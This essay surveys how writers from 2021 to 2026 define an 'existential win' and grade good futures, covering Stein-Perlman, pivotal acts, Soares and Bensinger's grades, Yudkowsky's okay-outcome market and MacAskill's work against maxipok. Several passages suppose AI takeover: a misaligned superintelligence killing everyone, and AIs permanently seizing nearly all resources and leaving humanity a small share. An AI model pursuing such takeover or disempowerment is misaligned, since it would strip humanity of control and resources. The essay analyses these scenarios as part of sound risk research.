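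With these numbers, completely solving the survival problem would raise the chance of a win from 9% to only 10%. Solving alignment would raise it to 18%, and solving governance to 45%. The chance of a win can't exceed the smallest of the three factors, so someone who thinks great use is unlikely should be pessimistic about a win even if the engineers succeed.

The chance of winning in the table also depends a lot on how a win is defined. The 36% in the third row would include "pretty good" futures like Earthly Utopia, along with any in which the operators do something terrible. If all of that 36% turned out to be pretty good, and pretty good futures counted as wins, the chance of winning would be 45% instead of 9%.

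Stein-Perlman acknowledged that the formula is rough. It assumes that humanity cannot win without powerful AI, or with an AI that doesn't obey its operators. It also makes the three problems look more separate than they may be. For instance, a government wise enough to wait until it can align an AI is probably more likely than most to use it well.

### The objection from ambition

Two days after the post appeared, a commenter called MaxRa doubted that a pretty good future was either likely or stable. Most visions of humanity's future prominently feature expansion into space, and MaxRa suspected that many people who think seriously about the long term already want what Stein-Perlman called great outcomes. MaxRa expected that group to grow as people became richer and learned how much more was possible, and thought an aligned AI would have to take the group's ambitions into account. The economist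 Robin Hanson had suggested that a central government might forbid interstellar settlement because it could not control distant colonies, but MaxRa doubted that the desire for control would be strong enough to hold everyone back.

Stein-Perlman replied that he didn't expect Earthly Utopia either, and had only used it to show how ordinary values could lead to disaster. He was more worried about a state that controls an aligned superintelligence and thinks about it in ordinary ways. Its leaders may never have heard of the long reflection, or earlier decisions may constrain them, and they may permanently close off the best futures while making choices that seem excellent at the time. He attributed the enthusiasm of long-term thinkers to selection, since most people who had thought about the subject so far came from the same small intellectual movements. He also expected an aligned AI to obey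 whoever controlled it, with no obligation to consider anyone else's ambitions.

MaxRa's argument is much stronger if the AI serves everybody, because even a minority with cosmic ambitions would then have some influence. If it serves one government, the outcome depends on whether that government's leaders come to share those ambitions before they make an irreversible choice. Neither writer had much evidence about that.

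The post is now labeled "No longer endorsed". Stein-Perlman gave no reason there, so the post is good evidence of what he meant by the phrase in 2021 but not of what he has thought since.

### Pivotal acts

Researchers in AI alignment were looking for a word for winning at about the same time. Yudkowsky had written a reference entry on "pivotal" events, which originally meant events that would make a large difference a billion years later, for better or worse. A commenter on LessWrong found this confusing, because destroying the world seemed far easier than saving it. The commenter would give very different answers about how hard pivotal acts tend to be depending on whether destroying the world counted as one.

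Yudkowsky let the commenter revise the entry. Since late 2021 it has reserved "pivotal act" for actions that make a large *positive* difference and called the bad events existential catastrophes. One reason given in the revised entry is that researchers kept finding they had no crisp way to talk about "winning" actions in particular. A pivotal act either secures a win or makes one much more likely.

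One of the entry's examples is an AI that copies the minds of fifty researchers into computers and runs them 10,000 times faster than normal, so that a century of their work takes less than four days. This wouldn't save the world by itself, since they might still fail to solve the alignment problem, but it would greatly improve the odds. The entry compares this to dealing from a pack in which a red ace stands for a good superintelligence and a black ace for a bad one. Raising the chance of a red ace from 10% to 90% is pivotal, while raising it from 50% to 51% is highly desirable but not pivotal.

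The definition is deliberately narrow because people are tempted to stretch such terms to cover whatever they already wanted to do. This had happened to some extent in the discussion Cotton-Barratt started in 2015, where one participant's list of "x-dreams" included drought-resistant crops and an end to anonymous shell companies. Both would be good, but showing that either would decide humanity's future would take a long chain of argument.

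But the entry does not specify how good a win has to be. In the example of the copied researchers, the choice is between an AI that achieves about 100% of the possible value and one that achieves about 0%. Bensinger made much the same assumption, that the future will go either almost perfectly or almost completely wrong, when he left "drastically" vague. People who expect this can talk about winning without defining it.

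### A win, a eucatastrophe and security

A win is an outcome, an existential eucatastrophe is a jump in expected value, and existential security is a lasting state of low risk. Each can occur without the other two. In the following examples, the best possible future is worth 100, extinction is worth 0, and a win is a future worth at least 90.

- **A win alone.** Suppose that humanity needs another 20 centuries to achieve everything it could, and faces a 10% risk of extinction in each of them. Its chance of getting through is 0.9 multiplied by itself 20 times, or about 12%. If it is lucky, it ends up with a future worth 100 without ever having been secure. There is no eucatastrophe on the way either, because each century it survives raises the expected value by only about a ninth.
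- **A eucatastrophe alone.** A breakthrough in alignment raises the chance of a future worth 100 from 10% to 60%, and so raises the expected value from 10 to 60. The remaining 40% risk is much too high for security. Ten years later a badly designed AI kills everyone.
- **Security alone.** Humanity already has a 95% chance of a safe and pleasant future worth 60. New safeguards raise the chance to 99% and keep it there, which increases the expected value only from 57 to 59.4. The future then turns out to be worth 60, which is well short of a win.

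The security example works only if a future worth 60 is not an existential catastrophe. It isn't one on Ord's account, because most of humanity's potential remains, but it is on Bensinger's, because humanity has lost far more than 10%. On Bensinger's account, then, a civilisation heading for such a future would not be secure. If a win means only that no existential catastrophe ever happens, lasting security makes a win very likely by definition. A civilisation can have lasting security without a win when some futures are too good to be catastrophes but not good enough to be wins.

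## How good a future must be to count as a win, 2022 to 2026

Zhang and Bensinger had disagreed about how much of its possible value the future can lose and still count as a success. From 2022, several writers addressed the same question by putting grades or numerical thresholds on good futures, though most did not use the phrase "existential win".

### From Strong Utopia to Strong Dystopia

Bensinger and Nate Soares, his colleague at MIRI, made one of these attempts in 2022, when they sorted futures into seven grades. The grades apply to everything in the part of the universe that humanity could reach before cosmic expansion or an alien civilisation's defended borders stopped it.

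| Grade | What it means |
|---|---|
| Strong Utopia | The future achieves at least 95% of its potential value. |
| Weak Utopia | It achieves less than that, but is at least as good as filling reachable space with glorious civilisations of ordinary humans, who lead safer and more fulfilling lives than ours. |
| Pretty Good | It is worse than that, but at least as good as filling reachable space with lives like that of a fairly happy person in 2022. |
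| Conscious Meh | It is worse than that, but no worse than an empty universe, and contains a lot of conscious experience. |
| Unconscious Meh | It falls in the same range, but contains little or no conscious experience. |
| Weak Dystopia | It is worse than an empty universe. |
| Strong Dystopia | It is about as bad as physically possible. |

The top grade is defined as a share of the value that was possible, while the next two are defined by comparison with lives we can roughly imagine. This makes Weak Utopia a very wide category. Soares thought that the best futures would contain minds far beyond ours, and that permanently giving up superintelligence would probably make the future "orders of magnitude worse". A future could therefore be a Weak Utopia and still lose 99% of its potential value, which would make it an existential catastrophe by every threshold suggested in the 2021 discussion.

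Soares also estimated how likely each grade was in different scenarios. In one, humans never build superintelligence or greatly enhance their own intelligence, and no aliens ever interfere. He gave odds of 10 : 50 : 2 : 5 : 5 : 1 for the first six grades and roughly zero for Strong Dystopia, which works out to about a 14% chance of a Strong Utopia and a 68% chance of a Weak Utopia. He still considered this scenario a huge tragedy compared with how well things could go.

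However, he expected aliens to arrive. If humanity went on indefinitely without superintelligence, he gave it a 20% chance of keeping control of its part of the universe, a 50% chance of being overpowered by aliens, and a 30% chance of being overpowered by an AI that aliens had built and lost control of. If humanity were overpowered, the outcome would depend on the values of the aliens or the AI. If humans built a misaligned superintelligence, he expected it to kill everyone and fill space with something worthless, such as tiny molecular squiggles, which would be an Unconscious Meh.

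Soares called these estimates "ass numbers" and warned that they were off-the-cuff, unstable and not based on any quantitative model. He gave them because he thought they were still more informative than words like "unlikely". When a reader asked whose idea of value the grades assumed, Bensinger suggested that people use their own.

### The market in okay outcomes

Yudkowsky chose a much lower threshold for a 2023 prediction market, *If Artificial General Intelligence has an okay outcome*. Traders assume that advanced AI turns out okay and bet on the reason. They use play money to buy and sell shares in possible answers, and the price of each answer serves as an estimate of its probability.

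An okay outcome has to meet two conditions. It must achieve at least 20% of the value that humanity could have attained by carrying out Yudkowsky's proposal about its volition correctly, and the people alive today must not die or suffer some other awful fate. A magnificent civilisation that began by killing everyone would therefore fail. (Yudkowsky made an exception for a scenario in which our civilisation collapses before it builds powerful AI and a wiser one later succeeds.)

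Bostrom had also used the word "okay", but for any outcome that avoids existential catastrophe. His standard can be stricter or looser than the market's, depending on how much value must be lost for an outcome to count as a catastrophe. A future with half of the possible value passes the market's test but is a catastrophe by Bensinger's, so by that test it is not okay in Bostrom's sense. If only a loss of 90% or more is a catastrophe, a future with 15% of the possible value is okay in Bostrom's sense but fails the market's test.

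In March 2026 traders' favourite explanation, at 17%, was that something simple "just works", such as training an AI to imitate people and then rewarding it for being kind. They gave 15% to ordinary alignment methods proving easier than Yudkowsky expected, and 13% to AI systems successfully doing the alignment research themselves. The market assumes an okay outcome, so its prices don't measure how likely one is. Yudkowsky warned that splitting success into a long list of stories can make it seem more probable than it is.

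When the market was discussed on LessWrong, one reader asked why 20% should be okay and 0.00002% should not. The reader expected that it would feel great even if an AI took nearly everything and left humanity the smaller share as a sort of pension. *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* (2025) estimates that about 4 billion galaxies are within reach, so the smaller share would be about 800 galaxies.

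Someone replied that both shares feel infinite to us now, but that people who had the smaller one would mind knowing they could have had a million times more. Another commenter compared the situation to playing Russian roulette while holding a lottery ticket, since surviving without winning the lottery is an okay result. Another objection was that it is rather disingenuous to warn of a bad outcome from AI if "bad" includes hundreds of galaxies full of flourishing humans. In what appears to be his own reply, Yudkowsky conceded that the line was "arbitrary and personal" and said that, given how bad things looked, he would settle for anything over about 20% but keep looking for something better if offered much less.

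The two sides were measuring different things. For somebody alive today, going from extinction to 800 galaxies makes an enormous difference, and going from 800 galaxies to 800 million probably makes very little. If value is instead proportional to the number of galaxies put to good use, the first change gains 0.00002 percentage points and the second almost 20. The warning about AI may be correct on either view, but someone told that the outcome will probably not be "okay" will almost certainly imagine something worse than the pension.

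### A comfortable life without control

*Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* argues that an outcome like the pension is likely if AI development continues on its current path. AIs would permanently control nearly all the resources within reach, and humanity would live on the rest. According to the essay, human life would then be about as good as those resources allow. Farm animals suffer because people extract something useful from them, and species die out when preserving them takes a lot of resources. A fully developed superintelligence would have no use for human labour or anything else humans could provide, and it could look after humanity with a tiny fraction of what it owned.

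The AIs would still have to care about humanity a little. The essay compares this to the concern people would probably feel for a civilisation of intelligent octopuses that they could save with little effort or risk. It suggests that training on human writing, or partly successful alignment, might produce at least this much concern.

Humans would still lose a great deal. A given amount of matter can perform only so much computation, so no human could grow into a mind as powerful as the AIs in charge. After the stars have burned out, a civilisation with few resources would also have to shrink or stop sooner. The essay therefore argues for a long pause in AI development, since keeping most of the galaxies would be well worth even a thousand-year wait.

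Some readers doubted that the AIs would leave humans anything. They argued that if the AIs surrounded the Sun with solar collectors, leaving a gap for the Earth might mean giving up as small a share of their resources as a couple of dollars is of a billionaire's wealth, but most people cannot get a couple of dollars from a billionaire by pointing this out. The author replied that a billionaire cannot afford to help everyone with a similar claim, whereas humanity as a whole is a single, conspicuous case. Another reader thought the arrangement was very fragile, because the AIs would let humanity die out if they cared slightly less and would share power with it if they cared slightly more.

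The author also conceded that a stingy superintelligence might kill everyone and later restart humanity from genetic data and internet archives. This would preserve the future of humanity on the essay's terms, but it would fail the market's test because the people alive today would be dead.

Humanity's share is far below 20%, so even the pleasant version fails that test unless the AIs do something valuable with the rest. This version resembles Earthly Utopia, in which humanity gives up everything outside the solar system, but in Earthly Utopia humans accept the limit themselves and nobody rules over them. The pleasant version is a win only if winning means that people survive and live well.

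The essay does not treat losing control as disqualifying in itself, because it assumes that if humanity has a long future, it will live under some kind of superintelligent government, even if alignment succeeds completely. On this view, what humanity loses in permanent disempowerment is mainly resources. Somebody who values self-government for its own sake would not accept that, and might refuse to call the future a win even if humanity kept 20% or 90% of the resources.

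### Why the best futures may be hard to reach

If a win has to be close to the best possible future, survival may be the easier part. *Better Futures* (MacAskill, 2025) distinguishes Surviving, the chance of avoiding a near-total loss of value this century, from Flourishing, the expected value of the future if we do avoid it. MacAskill's rough estimate is that the chance of surviving is above 80%, but he expects a surviving civilisation to achieve less than 10% of the value of the best feasible future.

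If the chance of survival is 80% and the average surviving future is 10% as good as the best possible one, the expected value is 8% of the best possible. Eliminating all risk to survival would raise this to 10%, a gain of 2 percentage points. Leaving the risk unchanged but making every surviving future as good as possible would raise it to 80%, a gain of 72 points, or 36 times as much. Improving the average surviving future from 10% to 12.5% would be worth as much as eliminating the risk, because 80% of 12.5% is also 10%.

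MacAskill concludes only that work on survival and work on Flourishing have roughly similar priority, not that people should stop working on survival. Nobody can make every future perfect, and he regards the difficulty of making progress on Flourishing as the strongest argument against his view.

He and Fin Moorhouse, who wrote part of the series with him, also named several grades of success. They define a best feasible future as one at the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go. This is lower than the best that physics allows, so their percentages are not exactly comparable with the others.

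| Name | Minimum value |
|---|---|
| Strong Utopia (Soares and Bensinger) | 95% of the future's potential value |
| Eutopia, or near-best future (MacAskill and Moorhouse) | 90% of a best feasible future |
| Mostly-great future (MacAskill and Moorhouse) | 50% of a best feasible future |
| Okay outcome (Yudkowsky's market) | 20% of the maximum attainable value, with existing people safe |

The worst future that still counts as a eutopia is thus very close to the one Bensinger called a catastrophe, which Zhang thought some people would call an existential win.

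MacAskill and Moorhouse compare reaching a eutopia to sailing to an uninhabited island. A large island close to port is easy to reach even with poor navigation, but to reach a small and distant one, the crew must either navigate well or send out several boats, only one of which needs to arrive. Similarly, society could still reach a narrow range of near-best futures if most people came to understand what is good and wanted it, or if a few did and could bargain with everyone else.

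The range may be narrow because value could behave like a product of several factors. Suppose a future's value is the product of five factors and humanity achieves 80% on each. The total is about 33%, which is too low for a mostly-great future. If humanity achieves 100% on four factors but only 10% on the fifth, the total is 10%. A rich, free and peaceful civilisation could lose most of its value this way if, for example, it mistreated conscious computer programs without realising they were conscious.

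Eutopia is much easier to reach if there is an upper limit to how good a future can be. *Beyond Existential Risk*, a January 2026 paper by MacAskill and Guive Assadi, describes a "common-sense utopia" of a hundred billion people who are free, very happy and at peace on an unspoiled Earth or beyond it. Hardly anyone would give up that future for a gamble with a 99.9% chance of painless extinction and a 0.1% chance of something better. This suggests that common-sense utopia has a significant fraction of the value of the best possible future.

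One way to express this mathematically is to add up everyone's wellbeing and then apply a function that keeps rising but never passes a ceiling:

V = f(v₁ + v₂ + … + vₙ).

The hyperbolic tangent, tanh, is one such function. Suppose that common-sense utopia contains 2 units of wellbeing and the best feasible future contains 2 billion. If value is total wellbeing, common-sense utopia has a billionth of the value of the best feasible future. But tanh(2) is about 0.96 and tanh(2 billion) is practically 1, so on the bounded view common-sense utopia has about 96% of that value and is a eutopia.

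The paper finds serious problems with this route to an easy win. The ceiling has to be low enough for most surviving civilisations to get near it, but high enough that we are not there already. The value of helping people today also comes to depend on how many happy aliens exist elsewhere, because they may already have brought total value close to the ceiling. Suffering is an even bigger problem. A future with ten times as many tortured beings seems about ten times as bad, so badness apparently has no matching limit. Humanity could reach roughly 10²² star systems, and if all of them were devoted to suffering, the harm would be so great that even a minuscule probability of it could outweigh every good future under the ceiling, making extinction look better than survival.

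### The case against maxipok

Maxipok, the rule of maximising the chance of avoiding existential catastrophe, works well if nearly all futures are either close to worthless or close to the best possible. MacAskill and Assadi call this assumption Dichotomy and reject it in *Against Maxipok*.

Their main example involves terrorists who can use engineered diseases to kill everyone. A strong world government would reduce the risk of extinction this century from 1% to zero, but would also make civilisation permanently more authoritarian and less diverse, reducing its value by 5%. If the future is otherwise worth 100, its expected value is 0.99 × 100 = 99 without the government and 95 with it, but following maxipok would still mean accepting the government.

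The paper splits the effect of any action into two parts. If *P* is the chance of avoiding catastrophe, *K* is the average value of the futures that avoid it, and the subscripts 0 and 1 mean without and with the action, then

change in expected value = (*P*₁ − *P*₀) × *K*₀ + *P*₁ × (*K*₁ − *K*₀).

For the world government, this is 0.01 × 100 + 1 × (−5) = 1 − 5 = −4. Under maxipok, only the first term counts.

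Bostrom suggested that Dichotomy might hold because any civilisation that is good enough will keep improving until it is close to the best. MacAskill and Assadi reply by imagining an immortal dictator, who might learn what is good and not care, or might avoid moral arguments for fear of being persuaded by them. A more optimistic argument is that people's selfish wants are limited, so once they are immensely rich they will spend nearly everything on doing good. But some people may have unlimited selfish wants, such as collecting galaxies, and others may sincerely try to do good but spend their fortunes on temples to the wrong god.

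MacAskill and Assadi are agnostic about whether the best use of resources is thousands of times better than almost any other, which would mean that a civilisation either finds it or achieves practically nothing. In one survey, more than half of respondents judged their most intense experience to be at least twice as intense as the next, which is some evidence that the best things are far better than the rest. But perceived brightness and loudness grow much more slowly than the physical stimulus, and pleasure may do the same.

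Even if the best use of resources is vastly better than any other, different groups may end up controlling different parts of space. If the groups that find the best use hold 30% of the resources and everyone else produces almost nothing of value, the future is worth about 30% of the maximum. Increasing those groups' share to 31% would improve the future without preventing any catastrophe. Such a division could last, because distance may make a star system very hard to conquer. AIs could also enforce a constitution indefinitely by keeping exact copies of themselves and checking that their goals had not changed. MacAskill and Assadi think permanent arrangements like these are at least as likely as extinction this century.

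A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum objected that maxipok is a rule of thumb, as Bostrom had said, and a rule of thumb cannot be false. It should be judged by whether people who follow it do better than people who follow another rule, and the commenter thought that MacAskill and Assadi had not shown that their alternative would pass this test. The commenter also proposed a weaker form of Dichotomy, in which most of the permanent mistakes whose effects we can predict may lose more than 90% of the future's value. Those mistakes would be existential catastrophes, so anyone following maxipok would already try to prevent them. The world government example involves a hypothetical permanent mistake that loses 5% of the future's value, so it shows that maxipok can fail but not that it often will.

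Another reader questioned the argument about dividing up space, because the successes and failures of very many groups should average out. Suppose that each of 10,000 equal groups independently has a 50% chance of using its resources perfectly and otherwise wastes them. The total will almost always be between 49% and 51% of the maximum, and changing one group will hardly affect it. The outcome would then depend on whether humanity survived until the division. However, this reasoning does not cover actions that affect all the groups at once. If better moral debate before the division raised each group's chance from 50% to 55%, the gain would equal that from raising humanity's chance of survival from 90% to 99%.

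There is also a political argument for maxipok. One commenter pointed out that the United States, China and Russia might agree not to end the world, but would find it much harder to agree on which values or institutions to make permanent.

### Viatopia

MacAskill responds to this difficulty by proposing that we aim for viatopia, a condition from which humanity could work out how to reach a near-best future. In *Better Futures*, he argues that getting closer to viatopia is the key priority today. In viatopia, existential risk would be very low, many moral views could flourish, many futures would remain possible, and people would make major decisions thoughtfully. The long reflection is one version of it. Viatopia requires more than existential security, since a civilisation can be perfectly safe and still have institutions that prevent its people from ever changing their minds.

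Forethought, the research organisation that published MacAskill's series, also published *What sort of post-superintelligence society should we aim for?*, which develops the idea and offers a provisional list of features. People would be able and motivated to reflect on their values, collective debates would let better arguments win over time, and the arrangement would be stable enough that nobody could easily overturn it. This stability may conflict with keeping options open, because the first people to design a viatopia could make mistakes that would then be hard to undo.

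Viatopia would put humanity in a good position to reach a near-best outcome, but humanity could still fail to reach one, so viatopia is not itself a win if a win must be near-best. People with different ideals can all want to reach viatopia, though, and each can expect a fair hearing there.

Wei Dai, a longtime contributor to LessWrong, doubts that anyone can build a viatopia without progress on how to do philosophy. A viatopia requires that better arguments win, but philosophers can't check an argument about what is good the way mathematicians check a proof line by line, and they have disagreed about some of the same questions for more than two thousand years. If AIs become very persuasive before anyone has a comparable test for such arguments, a society could hold a long, free and peaceful debate and still settle on the wrong answer.
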